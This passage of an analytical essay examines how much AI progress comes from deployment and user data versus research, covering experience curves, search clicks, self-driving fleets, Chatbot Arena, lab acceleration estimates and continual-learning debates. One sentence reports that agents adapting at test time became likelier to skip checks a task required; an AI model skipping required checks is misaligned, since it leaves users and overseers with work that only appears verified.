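They next classed each change by the kind of activity that had produced it. An improvement counted as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from routine manufacturing. Learning by doing included only one item, the share of modules that left the factory without faults, which contributed 7%. Adding up their other assignments gives research about 59% and economies of scale about 22%, with the rest coming mainly from silicon know-how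 in the computer chip industry. Some of these assignments are debatable. For example, Kavlak and colleagues put all of the savings from wasting less silicon under research, though routine manufacturing may also have contributed.

A 20% experience curve is therefore compatible with very little learning from production. But customers contributed much more than the 7% that came from learning by doing, because their purchases also paid for larger factories and companies' research. Kavlak and colleagues assume that private companies did half of the research. If that half is added to economies of scale and learning by doing, market growth accounts for nearly 60% of the fall in cost.

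### Research and productivity in the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that formal research may explain less of economic growth than people assume. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public research contributed the same amount, for a total of 0.4 points, or about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment.

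Learning from use explains at most part of the other 80%. Part of the growth comes from total factor productivity, the output that extra equipment and labour cannot explain, which rose by 0.8% a year. Research accounts for half of that. The other 0.4 points come from learning by doing, better management and the spread of known methods combined. On this accounting, learning by doing contributed at most about as much as research did.

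The 20% may also be too low, because research gives companies a reason to buy equipment. Firms buy computers, for example, only after someone has invented useful ones. In the standard growth model, a lasting rise in total factor productivity leads to more investment, and its full effect on output per worker is the initial rise divided by labour's share of the economy. If that share is 0.6, the figure Erdil and Barnett use, research's contribution rises from 0.4 points to 0.67 points, or 35% of the growth.

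Erdil and Barnett mention another objection, that the data miss how one firm's research benefits others. They answer that productivity varies between places and periods for too many other reasons for research to explain most of the variation. That seems right for the economy as a whole, but the economy-wide average includes restaurants and farms, where few people do research. It is a poor guide to frontier AI, where companies spend enormous sums on research.

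### What more clicks are worth to a search engine

Search engines are a closer comparison, because they learn directly from usage data. When people skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third one up. Google has argued that the benefit of such data runs out quickly, while its critics say that rivals need users to get the data they must have to improve.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured the benefit using records from Microsoft's Bing. They picked 43,991 queries that Bing had not seen in the previous year and followed each one for the next year. They judged quality by the click-through rate, the probability that a user clicks the top result.

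Allcott and colleagues compared each query with itself as searches accumulated. Comparing popular queries with rare ones would have been misleading, because many popular queries, such as "facebook.com", are easy to answer. The people searching may also change, since early searchers for a news story are more eager to click than later ones who only want to check a date. To exclude this effect, the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that they could predict from which page Bing had put at the top.

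The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. On the fitted curve, going from 1 search to 10 adds about 1.4 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 2.0. The first step takes 9 more searches and the second takes 9,000, so each extra search in the second step adds about 700 times less. Two earlier studies found broadly similar gains, one a little larger and one smaller.

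Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work because it extends a curve for new queries to much more popular ones. It is still one of the few direct estimates of how much additional use improves any product, and the effect is small. In their model of the US desktop market, sharing the data leaves Google's share at 88.9%, partly because most Google users would never find out that Bing had improved.

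American courts have given the data more weight. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively. The court noted that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and in 2025 it ordered the company to share some of its data with qualified competitors. But the 2024 ruling also cites internal experiments suggesting that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. That gives Google less reason to use its extra data to improve results, so its lead over Bing may be a poor measure of how much the data could improve search.

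### Rare cases and self-driving cars

Diminishing returns are weaker for rare queries, which make up a large share of searches. Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7% of Bing searches were for queries that people had entered fewer than 100 times in a year. A search engine can still learn something from ten more searches for an unusual error message, even if it has handled billions of other searches and is near the limit of what it can learn about "weather".

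Driving has the same long tail of rare cases, and mistakes do much more harm. By the end of 2025, Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software, while Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. Yet Tesla's customers still had to watch the road, while Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, so the number of miles driven can't be the only thing that determines ability.

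The companies made different engineering choices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of use. Waymo uses laser sensors and detailed maps, and limits its service to areas it has prepared, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras and lets its customers drive almost anywhere. Tesla's task was harder in that respect, and its data might prove more useful later. But the gap shows that engineering can matter more than a very large advantage in use.

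Most miles also add little useful training data, because they repeat familiar conditions such as an empty motorway. Suppose a particular kind of fatal mistake happens once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a year would encounter it about once a decade, while one that drives a billion would encounter it about ten times a year. In most years, only the larger fleet would have an example to learn from, and an average over all miles would hide this advantage.

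Showing that the mistake has become rarer takes even more driving than finding it. If the true rate were one in 100 million miles, a fleet would have a 37% chance of driving that far without seeing a case. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, it would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. Engineers can instead rebuild a recorded near miss in a simulator and vary the speed, the weather and the other cars thousands of times. The gain then comes from both deployment and research, as it does when engineers build coding tasks from user logs.

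## How much frontier progress can be traced to use

Several researchers have broken down the progress of language models by source, much as Kavlak and colleagues did for solar panels. They attribute it to computing power, algorithms and, in some cases, data. None of the main breakdowns has a term for deployment, so any gain from use is counted under the other terms. Training on users' corrections would count as better data or a better algorithm, and a training run that subscribers paid for would count as computing power.

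### What the published breakdowns measure

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A naive extrapolation of this trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over about 11 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced 6,930-fold of that gain to particular changes, which leaves a factor of about 3.2, or 12% of the total on a logarithmic scale, for everything else. Any direct contribution from training on usage data would have to fit within that remainder, along with other improvements in data.

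This limit is weaker than it looks because the estimates are based on how well models predict text, which misses most of what a model learns from users' feedback. The estimates also end in 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, before there was much use to learn from.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, sorts improvements in LLMs into five kinds: better learning algorithms, methods for handling longer inputs, engineering that gets more out of the hardware, better data, and changes that efficiency measures don't capture, such as reasoning and tool use. Records of how people use the models could contribute to the last two, but the essay doesn't estimate how much.

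Its main numerical example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less than the $43,000 that GPT-2 cost. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, learning algorithms by 5, engineering by 2.5 and better data by 8, which multiply to 600. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about a third of the saving. The author admits having no experience of training language models and chose these factors partly to fit the total, so they are only a plausible story.

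An experiment published in September 2026 measured the effect of data directly. The researchers took seven published recipes for building a model, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, and seven public datasets from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations of recipe and dataset and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. For models trained with 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, a tiny amount by current standards, six years of better data improved scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computation would have, while better recipes matched a 3.7-fold increase.

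The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But if they were fully independent, together they would produce a 44-fold gain (12.0 × 3.7). The researchers measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two may therefore overlap more than the researchers concluded, in which case the split between them depends partly on which one comes first.

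The researchers also warned against applying their result to frontier models. Small models benefit more from clean data because they have little capacity to waste. Many changes to model design were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot show.

Even if data does matter more than model design at the frontier, that is little evidence of how much deployment contributes. Most of the datasets were selections from the same web archive, so the gains came mainly from better ways of extracting and filtering text. The 2019 dataset used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 dataset, engineers did deliberate research, training a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. The newer datasets may also contain text that people wrote with earlier models, but the experiment did not test its effect.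 It also left out post-training, where developers would use most of their users' feedback.

### What developers may train on, and what they buy

Post-training has mattered enough that usage data could have made a large difference, depending on how much of the training material came from users. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from post-training and more computation for RL.

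The companies' terms limit what they can use. The table shows the default rules in late 2025. An API (application programming interface) lets customers connect their own software to a model.

| Company | Consumer chats | Business accounts | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer agrees | No training unless the customer agrees |
| Anthropic | May train unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer agrees | No training unless the customer agrees |
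| Google | May train unless the user turns the setting off | No training unless the customer agrees | May train on the free service, but not the paid one |

These defaults exclude much of the most useful material. A bank's programmers find out whether the model's code works, but the bank probably has a business account, which the defaults exclude. Consumer chats are available in huge numbers but more often end with a thank-you or silence than with a test result. Exceptions include programmers who use a coding agent on a personal subscription.

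The terms do not stop a company from learning in other ways. For example, it can count how often requests fail and then build its own training tasks for the same kind of work.

Developers buy a lot of training material that users might otherwise have supplied. Kourabi and Patel found more than 35 companies selling RL environments, the simulated workplaces in which agents practise. A copy of a website such as DoorDash often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of such copies. Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and financiers through other firms to write tasks and grade the answers. Kourabi and Patel estimate that one of these firms, Surge, had annual revenue of around $1 billion.

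DeepSeek trained V3.2 partly on free material, including 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Developers can make such tasks automatically, as they did for SWE-rebench, a public collection. Its pipeline starts with 450,000 pull requests and keeps only those where a test fails before the programmer's change and passes afterwards. After this and other filters, 21,336 remain, or about 5%. The tasks come from people's ordinary work, which need not have involved an AI system.

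These alternatives reduce the gain from deployment. Three hundred copied websites would cost about $6 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing power. If a shopping agent can learn to use a website from a copy, records of real customers using the site help it learn only slightly sooner. But developers can't learn from a copy what customers will ask for, and they may be buying what their logs lack. The purchases are better evidence that usage data is not enough on its own than of how much it adds.

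Google offers a better test because it owns products such as Docs, Sheets and Maps and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that it was mostly "a matter of time and politics" until Google used this behavioural data to train Gemini. If they are right, Gemini 3 became one of the leading models without that data. Google could still have trained on chats with Gemini, and its vast computing power may have made up for the data it did not use.

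### Developers with many users and developers with few

If developers needed users' data to build strong models, those with little of it should fall far behind. Developers of open-weights models are a natural comparison, since anyone can run these models on their own computers, and the developer never sees those sessions. The best open-weights models trail the leading closed ones by months rather than years.

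However, the gap does not show the maximum value of usage data, because the laboratories differ in other ways. Suppose an open-weights laboratory is six months behind, but would be ten months behind if it had not trained on the outputs of leading closed models. If having less computing power explains six of those ten months, the lack of usage data could explain the other four, even though computing power alone would account for the whole observed gap. Some of these laboratories also run popular chat services, so they do have some users.

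They can also buy the same material as everyone else. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to RL environments played a large part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic also suggests that the number of users is a poor guide to how fast a company's models improve. ChatGPT has long had far more users than Claude, yet Anthropic's models have recently improved faster. Use could still be part of the reason, because Anthropic's customers do a lot of programming, and the previous sections suggest that a model could learn more from a million coding sessions with test results than from many millions of casual chats.

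Customers' money may also matter more than their data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at 3–4 times a year and Anthropic's at 10 times. The frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This revenue helps pay for computing power, which Mertens and colleagues found could account for the entire rise in scores at the frontier. But better models also attract more customers, so a chart of revenue against capability, like an experience curve, would not show which caused the other.

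Unlike open-weights laboratories, Cursor has a great deal of use but lacks the resources to pretrain a frontier model. It built Composer on an open-weights base. Kourabi and Patel say that carefully selected user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, another coding company, to train competitive models of their own. Use can therefore help turn someone else's general model into a strong specialised one. But the base model did not come from Cursor's use, and Cursor measured gains of a few percent on most metrics from live training. Comparing Composer with its base would not isolate the effect of users, because Cursor's engineers also designed the rewards and the rest of the training.

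### What votes on Chatbot Arena taught a model

The most direct test of what users' questions add comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking that developers want to top. Developers also receive some of the questions that visitors ask their models, which they can learn from.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. The site also let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

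Singh and colleagues tested how much the Arena data helped by training a model with seven billion weights on three mixtures of examples. With no examples from the Arena, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from questions that visitors had asked on the site. With 30% from the Arena, it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%, more than double the rate without Arena data. The extra Arena data did not improve results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

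The model had therefore learned to do well on the kind of question Arena visitors ask, in the style they prefer. Some of this could be useful, since Arena visitors ask many of the same things as people who use a chatbot at home. But a benchmark made from users' questions will exaggerate the general value of training on such questions. If ArenaHard had been the only test, training on the data would have appeared to produce a large gain in capability.

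### Use by a developer's own staff

Public accounts of how fast the laboratories are improving focus on staff who use AI in their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models and that this speeds up its work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 assessing this effect. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

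Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

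These figures allow a rough estimate of the removal loss, the share of current progress that would disappear if the staff stopped using AI. If v is the current pace relative to the old one and s is the share of the acceleration due to AI, then

loss = s × (v − 1) / v

With v = 1.9 and s = 0.8, the loss is 0.72 / 1.9, or about 38%. In METR's alternative analyses, v ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which gives losses of 7% to 52%. When METR included models from all developers, v was 1.4, which gives a loss of 23%. The formula assumes that AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace, so it may underestimate the loss. Even at a company where models write most of the code, the loss is well below 100%, because without them people would still write code, but more slowly.

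Outsiders cannot check the most important inputs. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said in August that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In a confidential version, the company gave a central estimate only just under two and considered a figure above two plausible.

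The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. The comment points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were not good enough then to have caused that. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was later to apply RL to reasoning on a large scale. If so, AI would account for much less than 80% of the acceleration, and the removal loss could be close to zero.

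METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 but thinks AI is now the main cause. On nostalgebraist's reading of the public data, Anthropic's progress has followed a roughly straight line since the break. If both are right, the effect of the other factors must have faded about as fast as help from AI grew. That is possible, since a new training method may give a burst of easy gains, but it would be something of a coincidence. The public data is sparse and noisy, and METR saw private estimates of algorithmic progress that might settle the matter.

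OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some support to the sceptics. It shows that OpenAI's researchers took up coding agents quickly. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of activity for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices.

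OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, puts the median at $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. But research did not increase in proportion to activity. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that the amount of code changed per contributor had risen about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI, whose models are not far behind, should have seen a large effect too.

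The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, since agents could also help researchers choose better ones. It also depends on computing power. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its available computing power had grown a lot since 2025, so even the earlier rise in experiments cannot all be due to agents. Grendel1209's argument also does not rule out that Anthropic uses its models differently and more productively.

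Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But a month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, had called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the recent gains. These accounts may be hard to reconcile because no two companies measure acceleration in exactly the same way.

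### Why faster work does not mean equally fast progress

If engineers write code four times as fast, a laboratory's models improve less than four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. For example, if progress grows with the square root of researchers' labour when computing power is fixed, a fourfold increase in effective labour would double the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that the increase in effective labour from one of Anthropic's 2026 models was probably nearer 1.55-fold. Under the same assumption, that would raise the pace by only about 24%.

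Agents are also much better at some parts of research than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for October. Without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. When one part of research speeds up, the slower parts take up more of the total time.

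Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the models have become. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on benchmarks, and Lorica (2026) observes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark trends with companies' records of real work. In September, the trends implied that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam estimated about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the benchmark figure was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap could be due to impossible or badly specified requests in real work, which benchmark designers remove.

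### Where deployment and research merge

Use by a developer's own staff can improve its models in two ways. It can save researchers labour, which METR and Redwood tried to estimate, and researchers can learn from it how to improve the model, as they do from customer use. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully between early 2026 and the summer. Each intervention shows what a skilled researcher wanted the agent to do differently. A developer can study these sessions without relying on customers' consent, and they concern the work that produces the next model. No laboratory has published an estimate of how much its models gained from them.

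Even a detailed list of research tasks does not separate research from deployment. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier laboratory into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. "Running" covers both training runs and the deployment of finished models to the public. An agent that keeps ChatGPT online would therefore count as doing AI research and development, although it may add nothing to the next model. OpenAI used the list to classify its agents' output and found that output in all six phases had grown in 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

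In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track measures such as how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided, and what share of research spending goes on capital instead of labour. These would show how much research depends on AI. To find out how much progress comes from training on its staff's sessions with AI, a developer would also have to train two copies of a model, one on those sessions and one on an equal amount of other data. The same design would work for customers' chats, as Singh and colleagues showed on a small scale.

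The table gives the best measurement for each route and lists staff use separately from customer use. The routes overlap, so their effects cannot simply be added.

| Route from use to improvement | Best measurement | Frontier capability or product fit |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' responses | Live tests at Cursor and Tencent; 112% relative gain on ArenaHard but none on MMLU | Mostly product fit, with some new ability in coding |
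| Published outputs that enter pretraining | A small model solved three to five times as many planning tasks after five simulated releases | Capability, but no measurement at the frontier |
| Memories built up during work | Success rates 3 to 8 percentage points higher than with no memory in tests by Ouyang and colleagues | Capability of the whole system, often specific to one kind of work |
| Faults that customers reveal to researchers | No overall measurement | Could be either |
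| Customers' money | Computing power can account for the whole rise in frontier scores, but customers' share of the funding is uncertain | Frontier capability |
| Use by the developer's own staff | About 38% of Anthropic's current pace on METR's main figures, 7–52% across its analyses, and perhaps near zero on nostalgebraist's explanation | Frontier capability, as measured by benchmarks |

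## Whether learning on the job will overtake research

On the evidence so far, deployment mostly refines models that research has already made capable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that this will change. He expects training before release to make a model just competent enough to start work, and the work itself to produce most of its later improvement. The research group Forethought instead expects AI systems doing research inside a data centre to invent a much better way of learning first, and only then to learn the world's jobs.

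Both agree that today's models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data than a person to learn a skill. They disagree about whether a laboratory can fix that before its models have had years of experience in the economy.

### Patel's argument and the "Era of Experience"

In an earlier essay, Patel (2025) complained that language models never got better at helping with his podcast, whereas his human editors did. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after her first mistake and writing notes for the next one. The next student has never touched the instrument and won't learn to play it from notes, even if the notes improve.

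If models could learn as they worked, they would have an advantage over people, because many copies could combine what each had learned. One AI would in effect be learning every job at once, and might become superintelligent without better algorithms. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does.

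David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of RL, made a related prediction in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that agents would learn mainly from the results of their own actions instead of from human writing. But their "experience" includes practice in a simulator. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This required no customers, so it counts as deliberate research under the definitions used here. Agents could therefore come to learn mainly from experience without deployment contributing much.

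Silver's and Sutton's new companies are taking different approaches. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's start-up, valued at $5 billion, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Those systems practised in perfect simulators. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, and in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

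Patel's 2026 argument starts from a similar premise. He argues that a model can learn a skill with current methods only if a computer can check the result and the skill is "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because every copy can have its own version of the software. Ordering something from Amazon is easy to check but hard to grind, because Amazon would block a thousand bots going through its checkout. Winning an election or building a company may take years, and nobody can rerun the events to find out which decision mattered.

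He adds that workers can learn much of what they need to know only on the job, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model tends to make there. This knowledge eventually outgrows a context window, so it has to go into the weights. In Patel's sketch of late 2027, an agent works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the base model absorbs what the agent learned. The model then gets better at related tasks, takes those on, and learns from them in turn. By then, use has become the main source of improvement.

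Very little of what an agent learns in a week at one company reaches the next model. Patel exaggerates, though, in saying that laboratories currently waste this information and the 30–50% of their computing power that serves users. Developers already train on many consumer chats, and customers' payments fund research.

### How far simulated practice can go

The laboratories are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach models a general ability to recover from errors and find things out. An agent with that ability would not need to train on elections, because it could learn politics on the job. Patel accepts that whether this will work is an open empirical question. Part of his evidence against it is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse when they train on short contexts and then have to work with long ones. Patel thinks this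 hints that short practice tasks don't prepare a model for long projects, but admits that he may be reading too much into it. The remark was about the length of the input, so it is weak evidence about skills such as running a business.

Computer use has since improved, as Patel predicted once AI could build good copies of common applications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the best results yet in computer use and browsing. If training on such copies produced much of that gain, models can learn more from simulators than the slow progress of earlier models suggested. But a business must also learn what its customers want, and a copy of its website has no customers to learn from.

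### Whether one session can hold the lessons

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied on his blog, Interconnects, to Patel's 2025 essay. He thinks continual learning is a systems problem, which developers will solve with more context, better retrieval and more computation. He thinks the resulting systems won't learn as people do, but that users won't be able to tell the difference. He says hardly anyone has given a model all the relevant material. He had never given one his whole blog, for example, although by one model's estimate it would come to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window. He expected systems that seem to adapt rapidly to arrive by about 2027.

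Patel objects that working memory grows with every token. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weights model from Meta, he puts the growth at 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, Lambert's blog would take up about 160 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights. Patel also counts an hour of video as about a million tokens, so a video record of one worker's six months of full-time work, roughly 1,000 hours, would take up 320 terabytes. The weights have room for only 0.075 bits per token of training data, about 35 million times less than working memory uses per token.

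These numbers are for an older design, and newer designs store context more compactly. A system could also discard most of the video. The limit therefore depends on cost and on how well a system can choose what to keep.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, took a middle position in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay. He shares Patel's 2032 estimate and agrees that learning on the job would be very useful, but thinks models differ from people only in degree. They are worse at judging whether their own work went well and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities are improving. Greenblatt thinks better continual learning may well grow out of learning in context, and that in mid-2025 other weaknesses were holding models back in most useful tasks.

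Recent tests of learning within a session disagree. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played an obscure card game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted towards the score. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement, and all scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21. The models tried few of the possible decks and repeated a basic tactical mistake. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round to "fatigue", compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 points, so poor note-taking was not their only problem. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

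In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has now banned. Finding such a trick may involve learning, but a high score is evidence of learning only if the model did worse in its early games than in its later ones.

GPT-6 Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it carried out solutions in fewer actions than the human baseline. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9%, but according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, it came close to perfect only with a custom adapter. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* found that, across several generations of models, the speed at which agents learn during long tasks doubles about every three months. If that continued for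 a year, they would learn 16 times as fast.

This trend favours Lambert over Patel on whether models need new weights, but it wouldn't settle how much capability comes from deployment. A firm still gains from deployment when a model saves a memory of the firm's procedures. If such memories were enough, Patel would be wrong mainly about every copy benefiting from every other copy's work.

### Getting a lesson back into the weights

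Patel suggests putting a session's lessons into the weights through self-distillation, which trains a model to act without the session's context as it acted with it. This needs no automatic checker, so it could work for jobs that are hard to score. But *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) found that the on-policy version, in which the model learns from its own attempts, brought only marginal improvement on problems where every attempt failed. The model still learned a lot from training on answers it had written with the context. Patel mentions a similar remedy, in which a copy of the model that has the context rewrites the attempt from the first mistake onward.

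One experimental system shows that training agents during deployment can work better than keeping everything in context. *CLaaS* (2026) trained agents on single attempts collected as they worked. On a dataset of adversarial attacks, its final pass rate was three times that of in-context learning, with half the forgetting. The task was narrow, and success was easier to define than in most office work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studied updates to both context and weights. Agents with experience could avoid repeating their exploration, but they could also become more likely to skip checks that the new task required.

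A harder problem is that one user can teach a model little. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* points out that a single reply may imply several changes that apply in different conditions, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. Cursor's Tab avoids the problem by learning the same thing from every user, namely which edits programmers accept. Patel concedes that every online learning system shipped successfully so far has had to learn the same thing from huge numbers of users. His argument requires systems that learn different things for different users, which none of these does.

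His more speculative remedy is "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of what it has seen at work and practises in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, did something similar with Atari games. After two hours of real play it would probably beat a human novice, because it played dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. Building a simulation of a company would be much harder. Part of the gain from dreaming would also come from research, and the better dreaming worked, the weaker the claim that important skills can't be practised in a simulator would be.

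### What the millionth copy adds

Patel doubts that the first company to solve continual learning will leave the others behind. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicts that early versions will be limited, that rivals will copy them, and that human-level learning on the job may take another 5 to 10 years. Earlier feedback loops, such as those using data from chat users, did little to reduce competition between labs.

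Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies of a consulting agent might each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. He suggests that the gains might follow a power law. For example, if the error rate fell as N^(−0.1), where N is the number of copies, the first 1,000 copies would halve it, and it would take a million copies to halve it again.

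Returns could stay high for longer if each lesson allowed the model to enter a new occupation, where the first copies would again have much to learn. This depends on lessons transferring from one job to another. Patel wants models to learn on the job because each company is different, but the more companies differ, the less one company's lessons help at the next. If the lessons are general, a laboratory could collect them once from a few paid participants and wouldn't need a million deployed copies. The explosion he describes therefore requires lessons that are general enough to share but so varied that only very wide use reveals them. One example might be how to find out who really makes decisions in an unfamiliar organisation.

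### Forethought's order of events

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides future progress into three phases. In the first, developers continue to scale up their models until AI systems can do AI research as well as people. In the second, those systems improve AI software inside a data centre, with each advance speeding up the next. In the third, which comes only after this "software intelligence explosion", AI learns thousands of specific occupations. By then it learns at least as efficiently as a person, so it no longer needs millions of examples of every task.

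The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and a learning algorithm. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the method that trained it, can learn either game. Engineers developed the transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people now use that ability to learn string theory. So even if a network trained on digital tasks couldn't run a factory, the algorithm that trained it might be able to learn how.

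These examples support the distinction but are less convincing about jobs. AlphaZero had exact rules for every game and could play itself millions of times, so its success doesn't show that an algorithm developed in simulators will work where no simulator exists. People developed the transformer's other uses with large new datasets. Forethought answers that a laboratory can test for transfer as it goes. It could develop a method on coding and mathematics, try it on *World of Warcraft*, accounting software and government IT systems, and then check it on some real work. That would be good evidence, though success on the real work would matter more than success at all the earlier steps.

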